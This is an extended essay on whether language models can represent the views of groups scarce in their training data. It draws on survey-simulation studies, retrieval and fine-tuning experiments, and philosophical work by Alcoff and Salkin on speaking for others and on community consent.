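Many researchers defend a more modest version, in which models supplement people rather than replace them. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to look for flaws in an experiment before people take part in it. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) proposes using predictions to test a questionnaire and to decide which groups to sample more heavily. This last use could even help an absent group by sending interviewers to it.

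The modest version is much easier to defend because people's answers can overrule the model's, but it still carries risk. Anthis and colleagues reason that in exploratory work, finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. For a group that appears little in the training data, however, the model is more likely to miss a possibility than to raise a false alarm. If simulated villagers all favor the closure, the researchers may drop the question about it, leaving real villagers no chance to disagree. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) similarly warns that simulations may neglect marginalized groups because models' answers vary so little.

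### Interviews in the prompt

If the training data lacks a group's testimony, a developer can put some in the prompt. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of this. Its current version, revised in November 2026, uses the recent model Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The same people then answered questions from the long-running General Social Survey, took a personality test, played economic games and took part in five experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later, which shows how consistent people's own answers are.

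For each person, the researchers gave the model some information and had it answer as that person. They removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview or with each other, so that the model couldn't copy answers.

| Basis of the prediction | Matches with the person's survey answers |
|---|---|
| Always the sample's most common answer (no model) | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
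| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given only demographics, one of the strongest models of 2026 did barely better than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. The simulated people were also closer to one another than to the people they represented. Their answers matched those of a simulation with no information about the person 75% of the time, but matched the actual person's answers only 61% of the time. With an interview and survey answers, they matched the no-information simulation 64% of the time and the actual person 73%.

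The interviews helped more because of what people said than how they said it. Bullet-point summaries, which removed the person's way of speaking, still gave 68.7%. A random fifth of the transcript gave 67.1%, about three quarters of the whole interview's gain over demographics. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, one person who mentioned being a student never said whether they had a supervisor at work, but the model could infer that they probably had no job. The optimistic view depends on this kind of inference, which works here, but from something the person said.

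Interviews did not help with everything. In the economic games, where people made choices with real money, the error with both interview and survey answers was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.28 for a rule that predicts the average choice for everyone. Simulated experiments still exaggerated effects by a factor of about five, down from about eight with demographics. All participants were American adults who spoke English, and Park and colleagues leave open whether the method works as well elsewhere.

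*Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) reports a more discouraging result about "digital twins", which are simulations built from long surveys of particular people. On new material, the twins' answers correlated with those of the people they copied at only about 0.20 on average. This figure deserves some caution because Dahiya was summarizing other researchers' work and works for a company that sells a rival method.

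### Learning a language from a book

The prompt can also hold a document about the group. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The models received a linguist's grammar of the language, a word list and a small collection of translated sentences. The benchmark scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of characters it shared with a correct translation. The best model of the time scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

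*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) separated the book's explanations of Kalamang grammar from its translated example sentences. Almost all the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. The linguist's explanations, which are an outsider's account of the language, contributed very little, although the improvement had earlier looked like a case of a model reading a description of a language and then using it.

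A few examples are not always enough, even for a language with many speakers. About 120 million people speak Naija, or Nigerian Pidgin, mostly in everyday life. More text is available online in the West African Pidgin English of the BBC's news site, which is closer to standard English than Naija is. For *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?*, Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues (2024) took 500 sentences from the Naija Wikipedia. A bilingual speaker translated them into English, and a professional translator then put the English into the BBC's style. This let the researchers test models on the same content in both varieties.

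Researchers trained a small translation model on Nigerian newspaper articles translated into pidgin. When translating into English, it scored 83.4 out of 100 on pidgin sentences written in the BBC's style and 59.1 on sentences in the style of Naija Wikipedia, whose editors try to write the language as Nigerians speak it. Neither set was transcribed speech.

The 24-point drop overstates what the model failed to learn, because most of it reflects how much closer the BBC's pidgin is to English. The score measures overlap in characters and words. Before translation, the BBC-style sentences already scored 73.4 against their English versions, compared with 51.3 for the Naija sentences. The model's translations raised those scores by about 10 and 8 points, respectively.

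Translation *into* Naija gives better evidence of a real gap. With no examples, GPT-4o scored 51.7, about the score for leaving the English unchanged. Five examples in the prompt raised this by 3 points, but raised its score in the BBC style by 8.3. With examples, it tended to produce something between the two varieties, writing "suppose" where the Wikipedia editors write "sopos". Some of this is only spelling, and Naija has no standard spelling. But Naija has 120 million speakers, and a person who asks for it and gets the BBC's version is given the language of a neighboring group.

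### Retrieval from a curated collection

A prompt has limited room, and most of a large collection will be irrelevant to any one question. *Retrieval-augmented generation* therefore searches the collection for each question. Software converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt. A community can correct or extend the collection later without retraining the model.

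In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built such a system for judging whether online posts are insensitive to Bangladesh's Hindus, its largest religious minority, or the Chakma, its largest Indigenous people. Over a month, 22 members of the two communities contributed 132 posts that the majority often regards as harmless and explained what was wrong with them, drawing on scripture, documents about Indigenous rights and their own experience. When someone submitted a post, the system retrieved the two closest passages and GPT-4 wrote feedback in Bengali.

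Two experts, one from each community, compared GPT-4's feedback with and without retrieval on ten posts. One post told people who wanted the army out of the hills, where most Chakma live, that they didn't know how little they knew. Without retrieval, GPT-4 judged the post neither hurtful nor culturally insensitive. With retrieval, it described the post as possibly dismissive or condescending, and the expert on Indigenous issues found this description more accurate.

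The same expert pointed out a serious miss in the feedback on a post taken from a screenshot. The post called Indigenous people *upojati* (literally "sub-nation"), which they find offensive, and used an abbreviated Bengali obscenity about Indigenous women. The feedback recommended a better word than *upojati*, but neither version mentioned the obscenity. Das and colleagues suggest that the model may have lacked context, since their software kept the screenshot's text and discarded its image, or that it may systematically overlook the concerns of Indigenous women. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The miss is still worrying because new posts would be harder. The researchers took their test posts from the collection itself, so the system could look up community members' explanations of the posts it was judging.

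Retrieval in general also has this limit, because it gives the model only what somebody thought to explain, and only if the search finds it. An insult so obvious that nobody explained it may be missing from the collection, and the system then relies on what the model learned from other groups.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

A developer can also change the model itself by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. As the previous section showed, ordinary training offers little reward for learning which people hold which opinions. Fine-tuning on survey data does reward this, because every answer comes with a description of the person who gave it.

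Suh and colleagues collected 3,229 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, along with the share of each of 22 groups of Americans that chose each answer. They trained four openly available models to reproduce these shares. For a question with possible answers *a*, the training penalty was

Σ *p*(*a*) ln [*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)],

where *p* is the group's actual share for an answer and *q* is the model's probability. It is zero only when the model matches the whole distribution, so a model can't do well by always giving the group's most popular answer.

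The researchers then tested the models on questions about other topics. They measured error by how many people's answers would have to change, and by how much, for the predicted distribution to match the real one. Always predicting an even split gave an error of 0.178. Llama-2-7B, the smallest model, scored 0.173 before fine-tuning, so telling it which group to represent made it barely more accurate than an even split. Fine-tuning reduced its error to 0.106. Two random samples from the same group would still differ by about 0.031, so fine-tuning removed a little under half of the error that could be removed. It also helped on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, where errors were about 40% smaller than with the best alternative method.

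Suh and colleagues left some groups, including all age groups, out of their fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning still closed 44.7% of the gap for age groups on average, compared with 46.7% for the groups in the data. This does not necessarily prove that a model can learn to speak for people whose views it was never trained on.

These groups were absent only as labels, though. The training data had no entry for Americans over 65, but it had entries for Southerners, Republicans and college graduates, and the averages for those groups included the answers of many people over 65. The data also covered people who hadn't finished high school and people with college degrees, and the groups left out included high school graduates, who fall between them. Estimating the answers of a group that falls between two known groups is a useful ability, but it doesn't extend to a people with its own language, religion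 and economy, who don't fall between any of the groups in the data.

Fine-tuning can also improve a model's estimate of a country's average without making it more accurate about groups within that country. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) trained six models on answers from Mexico in the World Values Survey. On new questions, the models' average answers for Mexico moved 0.038 closer to the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1. A score for accuracy about groups within Mexico, such as older women or unemployed men, fell slightly, by 0.010. That score combines how close the model's answers for each group are to the real ones, how much the groups differ from each other, and whether the right groups differ. Across all the models and questions tested, with or without fine-tuning, the last of these was usually the worst. The median correlation between the real pattern of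 differences and the model's was only about 0.06.

The two studies used different training data, which may explain their different results. Suh and colleagues trained their models on separate answers for each group, while the Mexican data gave one national answer per question. Training on national answers gives a model no new information about how Mexicans disagree with one another.

### From some answers to others

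If a model could use a person's survey answers to infer how they would answer other questions, a short survey of a rarely heard group would reveal much more about it. Ku, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using a 2024 election survey in Taiwan. (Despite the title, the transfer is between questions in the same survey.) They gave three models each respondent's demographics and answers to 28 questions, and asked the models to predict that person's answers to 14 others. The prompt also included the overall distribution of answers in the population, so the models didn't have to guess which answers were common in Taiwan.

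The best language model got 52.1% of answers exactly right. Always giving the most common answer got 46.6%, and a conventional statistical model trained on about 960 other respondents got 58.3%. Ku and colleagues emphasize that the language model reached roughly 90% of the statistical model's accuracy with no such training. But always giving the most common answer requires no knowledge of the respondent, and the language model improved on that baseline by a little under half as much as the statistical model did.

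The models did much worse on some questions than others. They averaged 67.2% on which party would best improve welfare, about as good as the statistical model. On whether Taiwan should be independent or unify with China, they averaged 23.3%, compared with 56.1% for the statistical model. They did this poorly even though the prompt included the respondent's national identity and opinions on how fast to pursue independence or unification. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models hedge on such a sensitive subject. Whatever the cause, the models were worst on the central question of Taiwanese politics, which has no close parallel in American or European politics.

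A statistical model trained on the Taiwanese respondents' demographics alone predicted 47.0% of answers correctly, hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. People of the same age, sex and education disagree a great deal. So when a language model given only a demographic prompt fails to predict individuals' answers, that doesn't necessarily mean it lacks information about the group. To speak for a group, a model needs to get the range of answers right, which it can do without predicting which member gives which answer.

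### Inference without testimony

Nearly every method that worked in these tests used words or answers from the people concerned. Park and colleagues interviewed them, Das and colleagues collected their explanations, and the useful part of the Kalamang book was sentences in Kalamang. Fine-tuning used thousands of survey answers. Once a model has such material, the group is no longer absent in the sense that matters. The methods are promising for groups that somebody can ask, because a little testimony helps a lot, but their success is weak evidence that a model can represent people who have contributed nothing.

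A model that has read little by a group's members must infer their views as a demographer would, from a description of the group and whatever outsiders wrote about it. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a test of this on the European Social Survey. The median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 without a country label and 0.52 with one. A country's name therefore gives a model real information about how its people will answer, but a correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between countries. European countries are also among the best documented in the world, so a comparison across 125 countries, which a later section discusses, is a better test of how well models represent people they have read little about.

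*UnexpectedParrots* reports a smaller test in which models played economists and laypeople. One would expect economists to be less affected by how a question is worded, and there is plenty of text about economists from which a model could infer this. Only one of the models tested showed the expected difference. Given the same description, different models produced significantly different patterns of answers, and at most one of those patterns can be right.

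So a model can sometimes infer a group's views without the group's own testimony. This requires good records of the group's circumstances and statements from similar people elsewhere about what they think. Such statements are likely to exist about a fishing ban, but much less likely to exist about what counts as an insult to Chakma women or about a custom found in only one village.

Nobody can tell from a model's answer alone whether the people it was inferred from are similar enough to the group it describes. In the village example, the estimate was 30% whether the true share in favor was 30% or 62%, and a model would give the same reasons for it in both cases. But if somebody asked 30 randomly chosen villagers and checked whether the share in favor was closer to 30% or 62%, they would pick the right figure about 19 times in 20. A model can then help work out what the villagers' answers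 imply for questions they weren't asked.

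## The view that accuracy does not give a right to speak

On the third view, the ministry would have no right to treat a model's answers as the fishing village's even if the model made no mistakes. Such a model would favor the closure in 30% of its answers, as the villagers do, and give the reasons they would give. Most of the argument for this view predates language models and comes from philosophers writing about people who speak for others.

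### Alcoff on speaking for others

Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, wrote semi-fictional accounts of Native women's lives in the first person, as though she were Native. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked her to move over, saying that her books disempowered Native authors. She agreed. *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, by the philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991), opens with this case and notes that nobody had questioned Cameron's intentions.

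Alcoff's argument has two premises. The first is that a speaker's social position always affects what their words mean and whether listeners accept them. The second is that some positions are allied with oppression, so a privileged person who speaks for a less privileged group can make its situation worse while trying to help. She concludes that research is necessary for speaking for others but isn't enough to justify it.

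Alcoff's clearest example compares the same claim from two speakers. In 1989, before planning an invasion of Panama, President George H. W. Bush told the public that Panamanians wanted democracy and wanted their ruler, Manuel Noriega, gone. Panama's opposition had been making the same claim about Noriega almost word for word, so Bush would have scored nearly full marks on a test of fidelity to the opposition's views. But Alcoff argues that, coming from Bush, the claim strengthened the idea that the United States was on the side of democracy in Latin America and hid its support for violence there.

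Alcoff also holds that a speaker's position affects whether a claim is *true*, which is harder to accept. She admits that listeners' prejudices about who to believe don't establish this, and she relies on theories in which truth depends partly on the conversation. Someone who rejects those theories can still accept the rest of her argument, because Bush's sentence could be true whoever said it, yet have different effects depending on the speaker.

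She also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate speaking *for* a group from speaking *about* it, since describing people's situation often amounts to arguing for them. A class handout, MIT's *Privilege and Speaking for Others* (2014), asks students whether there are really no differences between the two. At least one difference matters to the village, because a document headed "The village's response" appears to fulfil the ministry's duty to consult, while an encyclopedia entry on the village does not.

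### Why silence isn't always safer

Some feminists concluded that people should speak only for themselves. Alcoff thinks this is sometimes right but rejects it as a general policy. She describes a prominent theorist who was due to lecture on the political problems of postmodernism. He announced that as a white man he couldn't speak for feminist and postcolonial critics, and lectured on architecture instead. Nobody gained from this, since keeping quiet leaves the dominant account in place. It can also be a way to make oneself immune to criticism.

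Her main counterexample is Rigoberta Menchú, a K'iche' woman from Guatemala. After the army tortured and killed her parents and brother, Menchú learned Spanish and travelled abroad to tell people about the massacres. She claimed to speak for all poor Guatemalans, including more than thirty Indigenous communities whose languages and customs differed from her own. Her testimony raised money and put pressure on governments. She also knew that people who speak for others can misrepresent them, since officials and landowners had paid interpreters to mistranslate K'iche' speakers.

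The main objection to the third view is that if an unelected speaker can help stop a massacre, insisting on authority first may leave the worst-off groups with nobody to speak for them. For example, the ministry may be about to decide on the fishery tomorrow, when the village is two days away by boat and no one at the hearing knows anybody there. A model that correctly estimated support at 30% might prevent a ruinous closure. Refusing to use it would protect the villagers' right to speak for themselves at a moment when they can't exercise it.

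The objection does show that somebody should put the estimate in front of the ministry. It doesn't show that a model should pose as a villager. An official could tell the hearing that about 70% of villagers probably oppose the closure and that nobody has asked them. The ministry would then know what the village is likely to think and also what it had failed to do. A first-person answer from a simulated fisherman leaves out the failure. (It also matters who set the deadline. If the ministry did, it can wait for the boat.)

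Alcoff would have people ask four things before they speak for others:

1. Why do I want to speak here? She thinks the urge often comes from a desire for control, and that people should often resist it.
2. How does my position bear on what I am about to say? An opening disclaimer doesn't answer this, because it leaves listeners to work out what the speaker's background has done to the argument. Meta's label on Liv was a disclaimer of this sort.
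3. Who can hold me to account, and am I prepared to listen to them?
4. Where will these words go, and what will they do there? She calls this her central point.

She would rather people spoke *with* others than for them, wherever a real dialogue is possible.

### How an audience makes a spokesperson

On December 8, 1955, four days into a boycott of segregated buses in Montgomery, Alabama, the mayor asked a Black delegation who its spokesman was. Everybody looked at Martin Luther King, and the mayor told him to come forward. Salkin (2021) uses this scene in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* to explain *audience uptake*, in which an audience takes one party to speak or act for another. An *informal political representative* is someone who comes to speak or act for others this way, without an election or other systematic selection.

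On Salkin's account, uptake by an audience is enough to make someone a group's representative. Neither the group nor the representative has to agree, and the representative needn't even know. For example, the few residents who attend a small town meeting may be representing everyone who stayed home. Salkin argues that uptake brings duties to the group because it gives the representative power over how the audience sees the group, but she doesn't regard uptake as a kind of authorisation.

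Sometimes a person is taken to speak for a group despite trying hard to refuse. *Representation and Epistemic Violence* (Townsend and Lupin, 2021) draws on Elizabeth Ganter's interviews with Aboriginal civil servants in Australia. One of them, whom Ganter calls Jay, kept telling colleagues to ask Aboriginal people themselves. They still took whatever he said as the Indigenous perspective, and he eventually stopped answering such questions and met them with a blank face. The communities his colleagues should have consulted had no say either.

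Townsend and Lupin also describe consultations for REDD+, a United Nations program that pays developing countries to protect forests. In Uganda, the organizations responsible for consulting local communities divided people into groups such as bricklayers and charcoal dealers, and invited "representatives" of each who had no mandate from anyone. In Nigeria, organizers chose people they considered typical of rural villagers. Townsend and Lupin accept that a typical member can help show how the average member might respond. But the organizers mistakenly treated these people as spokespersons, when the right to be consulted belonged to the community as a whole.

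A persona prompt produces the same kind of stand-in. A simulated 45-year-old charcoal dealer gives, at best, the answer a typical charcoal dealer would give. That answer may be good data, but it can't be a community's reply to a consultation, because being typical of a community doesn't give anyone the authority to reply for it.

Townsend and Lupin hold that someone can speak for a group only if the group has authorised them, they mean to speak for it, and the audience recognises that they are doing so. They think Salkin's account gives audiences too much power, and that it would vindicate governments that get a community's "consent" by talking only to members who will give it. That seems unfair to Salkin, since she holds that representatives can rarely bind a group, and only with the group's support. Much of the remaining dispute is over who should be called a "representative". On either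 account, a ministry does not obtain a village's consent by recording a simulated villager's yes.

### Who is speaking when a model answers

Salkin defines an informal representative as a person or group, so a language model doesn't qualify, however many people take it for one. It may also fail Townsend and Lupin's condition on intent, if Bender and colleagues are right that models don't mean anything by their output. Even if they are wrong, a representative must be able to carry out its duties and answer for them. An AI agent could telephone every household in the village, but only if someone sets it up to do so, and the villagers can't take a complaint about the result to the software.

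The deployer, meaning whoever writes the persona prompt and presents the answers to an audience, is usually the best candidate for the speaker. The deployer chooses the group, the questions and the listeners, and can stop at any time. Similarly, the Native writers who objected to the Native narrators in Cameron's books took their complaint to Cameron. The developer is responsible for what a deployer can't see or change, such as which voices the model learned. It is also the obvious speaker when it deploys the character itself, as Meta did with Liv. If the ministry writes the prompt and reads the answers, it is both speaker and audience, and nobody else is there to notice a mistake.

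A village could hold a meeting to decide whether to authorise a model to speak for it. Blind people have no membership roll and can't all meet, though organisations of blind people could approve a particular use and others could object. Townsend and Lupin point out that a group can limit a spokesperson's authority to certain topics and settings. It would be reckless to authorise a model without such limits, because the developer may replace it next month, and different models can give different answers to the same description. A careful authorisation would specify the model version, the questions it may answer, the audience and an end date.

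Authorisation wouldn't remove every problem. Alcoff notes that an authorised speaker still has to interpret what the other person wants, unless the speaker only reads out a text the person supplied. A model that read out the village's statement word for word would come close to that exception, but it would have to interpret as soon as it answered an official's follow-up question.

A group can correct a model, but this depends on the deployer. A villager who tells a chatbot that it is wrong may get an apology and change the rest of that conversation, but the next official to use it starts from the same prompt as before. A lasting correction requires access to the prompt, the training data or a collection that the model consults, such as the one in Bangladesh to which Hindu and Chakma contributors added explanations. Dismissing the model is harder, because members can only protest unless the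 deployer has promised to switch it off when the group asks. If the developer has published the model's *weights*, the internal numbers that training adjusted, anyone with a copy can keep prompting it to speak as a villager.

### Salkin's duties in the village

In *Democracy within, justice without*, Salkin (2021) lists eleven complaints against informal representatives of oppressed and marginalized groups. Three concern misdescription: representatives may get the group's interests wrong, overlook members less privileged than themselves, or make the group look more uniform than it is. A perfectly accurate model would avoid these three. Most of the others concern power, and better accuracy does little to address them. For example, representatives may be unauthorised or impossible to remove, or they may concede too much or attract all the attention to themselves.

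She doesn't conclude that such representation is always wrong, because these groups often have no other voice where people make decisions about them. She proposes two sets of duties. *Democracy within* requires representatives to consult the people they represent, welcome their criticism, be open with them about what they are doing, and avoid becoming indispensable. *Justice without* requires representatives to use their position in front of an audience to reduce the group's oppression or marginalization.

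Suppose a ministry is legally required to consult a village and hires a firm to build a simulated panel of villagers. Officials question the panel at the hearing and record its answers in the minutes as the village's position. Treating the answers this way is audience uptake, so on the reading above the firm now has duties.

To consult the villagers, the firm has to ask what they want the panel to tell the ministry. This is different from surveying their opinions, since people hold opinions they wouldn't want read out at a hearing. Salkin's standard is best efforts, so if storms have cut the village off, the firm can turn to proxies, such as relatives in the city or former residents.

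To be open and welcome criticism, the firm should tell the villagers about the panel before the hearing and give them its answers afterwards, over the radio if few of them can read. It should also give them a way to complain. Salkin argues that the harder it is to consult a group in advance, the stronger the duty to make later criticism possible.

The duty that conflicts most with the firm's interests is to avoid becoming indispensable. Salkin wants representatives to train their own competitors and replacements, which here would mean paying for villagers to attend hearings and learn the procedure. But the firm's selling point is that the ministry no longer needs to bring anyone over by boat.

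Justice without raises the problem that a more accurate panel can do more harm to the group it speaks for. Suppose the villagers plan to ask for $5,000 per household in compensation but would settle for $2,000. If an official asks the panel for the lowest sum they would accept, the accurate answer is $2,000, and giving it could cost each household $3,000. A competent delegate would refuse to answer. Salkin recounts a similar complaint about Booker T. Washington, who in 1895 offered white Southerners the cooperation of Black Americans without demanding equal rights. W. E. B. Du Bois objected that the white public was only too willing to reply, "If that is all you and your race ask, take it."

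The audience also matters. Salkin observes that a representative may rightly avoid telling the police about a group of homeless people if the police are likely to harm them. Fishery inspectors could use an accurate panel to learn which sort of household fishes out of season, so someone would have to bar them from asking.

These duties can conflict. Salkin imagines King being offered a good deal on bus seating that he would lose if he first asked the riders to approve it. She thinks he should normally ask them anyway, because oppressed people have as strong a claim as anyone to be treated as equals. This presumption weakens if the group has endorsed the representative or has other ways to be heard. In rare cases it also weakens because the need is dire, as when a deal would protect people from violence, injury or death, but a ministry's wish to finish before the end of the budget year doesn't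 meet that standard.

A firm that did all of this would have visited the village, collected its instructions and paid for delegates to attend. The panel would then have little left to do, although a simulated panel of *officials* might help the delegates practise.

### When an outsider is the better representative

None of these duties requires the representative to belong to the group. Salkin (2018), in *Informal Political Representation*, rejects the rule that only a group's members, or people like them, may represent it. She argues that we should sometimes prefer a representative who is neither, and that deferring to members is not always best for the group.

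Examples in her later work suggest why. Undocumented migrants may face serious consequences if they become visible. Elected politicians avoid taking up the cause of registered sex offenders because they fear losing votes. Young children don't know enough about their political interests to argue for them. In each case, an outsider may be able to speak for the group when its members or elected politicians can't do so safely, or at all.

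One of the better arguments for using a model is that nobody can deport it or vote it out. It could present migrants' complaints to a public meeting in its own wording, so that no official recognizes who made them. However, this argument applies only if migrants actually made the complaints. Migrants also cannot penalize a model that gets their complaints wrong, so the deployer's accountability matters more than it would if the advocate were a human living in the same town.

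### Participation and knowledge

Companies and researchers often promote simulated participants as a cheap way to include more kinds of people. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, argue that the substitution conflicts with the reasons for involving people at all: representation, inclusion and understanding. Their review covered 13 technical reports or research articles and three commercial products, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?*

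An election illustrates the point about inclusion. Suppose a pollster could predict every vote correctly. If a government canceled the election and seated the predicted winner, the result would be the same, but voters would lose the power to decide it, and with that any control over a pollster who began to cheat.

How much it matters that a model replaces people depends on what they were taking part in. A shampoo company that surveys its customers wants information and doesn't owe them a vote on the scent. If simulated customers gave it the right information, the real ones would lose little beyond a small payment. Deaf patients on a panel that helps write a hospital's guidelines have some power over those guidelines, and they lose it if a model replaces them. Patients can also tell the hospital that it is asking the wrong questions, which a model that only answers the questions it is given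 won't do.

A related argument uses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of *epistemic injustice*, which means wronging people in their capacity as knowers. Listeners do this when prejudice leads them to believe a speaker less than they should. It also happens when a society has no concept for what some of its members experience, so those members struggle to understand it or explain it to others. *Can LLM-generated synthetic data be representative?*, a position statement, applies the idea to simulated people. Persona prompts usually consist of identity categories, and relying on stereotypes about such categories leads prejudiced listeners to disregard what a person is telling them. The statement also argues that nobody can check a silenced group's simulated voices without collecting real ones, and that anyone who has collected real ones could use those instead.

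A few dozen real interviews can be enough to check a model, which weakens the dilemma. But the worry about prejudice remains even if the model passes. Suppose a woman from the village tells officials that she wants the fishery closed. They have already seen the panel's accurate finding that 70% of villagers don't want this. They may decide that she isn't a typical villager and give her opinion less weight, although she is one of the other 30%. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists "essentializing identities" as one of the fallacies, and treating a group's majority opinion as the mark of a real member is a good example of it.

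A group can also lose credit for what it knows. Davis (2018), in *On Epistemic Appropriation*, describes how dominant audiences take up ideas that marginalized people developed, detach them from those people, and use them in ways that mostly benefit the powerful. A model seems to fit this description if it has learned disabled people's ways of describing inaccessible buildings and offers them to an architect without mentioning disabled people. Learning those descriptions more accurately would only make the fit closer. This complaint applies to groups whose writing is in the corpus without attribution, but it can't apply in the same way to people who wrote none of it.

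Accurate words are also not enough in testimony. Alcoff (2021), in *‘To Possess the Power to Speak’*, argues that survivors' first-person speech remains important to changing how societies deal with sexual violence. Salkin makes a related point about the Me Too movement, in which the number of survivors who came forward showed how ordinary such violence is. Ten thousand simulated posts might be indistinguishable from the real ones, but they would not show how ordinary the violence is, because none would come from a person who had experienced it.

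### When absence is a decision

It is easy to think of a group's absence from a corpus as a gap that developers should fill. Some communities want to be absent, or want to set the terms on which they appear. *Indigenous data sovereignty* is the principle that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about themselves, their lands and their knowledge. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published four principles for putting this into practice, known by the initials CARE:

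- *Collective benefit*: Indigenous peoples should benefit from the use of the data.
- *Authority to control*: they should have the power to govern it.
- *Responsibility*: people who use the data should show how that use supports the community's self-determination.
- *Ethics*: the community's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, from collection to reuse.

The CARE principles were a response to an open data movement that focused on making data easy to find and share. A developer that takes everything on the public web without asking anyone departs from these principles almost completely, however good the resulting model is.

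A second standard is *free, prior and informed consent*. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), governments should seek it through a people's own representative institutions before adopting measures that may affect that people. The declaration doesn't mention training data, but its terms are easy to apply. "Free" rules out pressure, "informed" requires an explanation of what the model will do, and "prior" rules out copying first and offering an opt-out later. A later opt-out is also hard to honor because developers can't easily remove a text's influence from a trained model. Townsend and Lupin stress that the right to be consulted is collective. One member who posts a traditional story online has therefore not consented for everyone else whose story it is.

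Communities have various reasons to refuse. Custom may allow only certain people to tell a story, or only in a certain season, but a chatbot will tell it to anybody at any time. Descriptions of medicinal plants or sacred places can attract companies and looters. A people whose language earlier governments tried to stamp out may resent paying a foreign company for a product that uses it.

A collective right does not settle who decides for the group. Elders may refuse a chatbot that speaks their language while their grandchildren in the city want one, and Townsend and Lupin warn against assuming that everyone in such a community agrees. Giving the decision to the community's own institutions is better than leaving it to a developer, but those institutions can override a minority of members.

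Refusal also has a drawback, because outsiders will keep writing. If the villagers withdrew their texts, the model's answers to a prompt with no useful cue would hardly change, but its answers to a prompt with the local word for the fish would favor the closure 80% of the time instead of half the time. Withdrawal therefore does the most harm when the model could otherwise have identified the villagers' voice. A community might reasonably decide to accept that harm, or to build a system of its own.

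A model can still speak in a community's name when the community has stayed out of the corpus, because the model can infer what members think from outsiders' records. Rules about who may copy data don't cover these guesses. If a community has kept something private, a correct guess may do it more harm than a wrong one. Developers could train models to decline to guess, but they would have to know which communities object and to what. That is hard to learn about the Sentinelese, who have so far made their wishes known only by turning boats away.

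## Does accuracy fall when a group is scarce in the training data?

If members of a group have answered a survey, researchers can compare their answers with a model's to measure how accurately the model speaks for them. Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) describes an early attempt, which covered 60 demographic groups in the United States. The models reflected the views of people aged 65 and over, widowed people and regular worshippers especially poorly. Models given extra training with human feedback represented the public less well than models without it.

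Later work has qualified the finding about human feedback. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of people's answers and compared 13 models before and after post-training. Post-training greatly improved predictions on questions where most people agree, but worsened them on questions where people are most divided. Researchers now often ask a model what percentage of a group would choose each answer. In the same tests, this worked far better for post-trained models than reading their next-token probabilities.

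Models are still less accurate when asked about people with a particular level of religious practice. Hu and colleagues scored predictions on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming that people split evenly between the answers. Scores were about 10 points lower for these groups than for the general population, compared with about 1 point lower for men or women. The researchers picked questions on which groups differ a lot, so these drops are probably larger than usual. Religious writing isn't scarce on the web, so a shortage of text probably isn't the only reason models get groups wrong.

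### Differences between countries

In its World Poll in 2021 and 2022, Gallup asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many other people in their country they thought would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people guessed that only 43% of others were.

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested whether four models could predict the average guess in each country about how much other people there support climate action. For Peru, for example, the models had to predict what Peruvians think about other Peruvians, rather than what Peruvians would do. Each prompt named the country and gave its people's average age, education and religiosity, some economic figures, the average temperature, and the share of people who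 had said they would pay for climate action.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points, Llama 4 Maverick's by 7.0, GPT-4o mini's by 13.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 14.8. A conventional statistical model trained on 80% of the countries was off by 4.8 points on the rest, so Claude matched it without that training. All four language models are much less capable than the best ones of late 2026.

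Every model made larger errors in countries with less internet use and lower GDP per person. These relationships were very unlikely to be due to chance, but internet use accounted for only 8% to 24% of the variation in error between countries, depending on the model, and GDP per person for only 11% to 27%. Both upper figures come from Gemini, the least accurate model.

These percentages mean that learning a country's internet use would narrow the uncertainty about a model's error there by only 4% to 13%. If a factor accounts for a share R² of the variation, the remaining spread is √(1 − R²) times the original.

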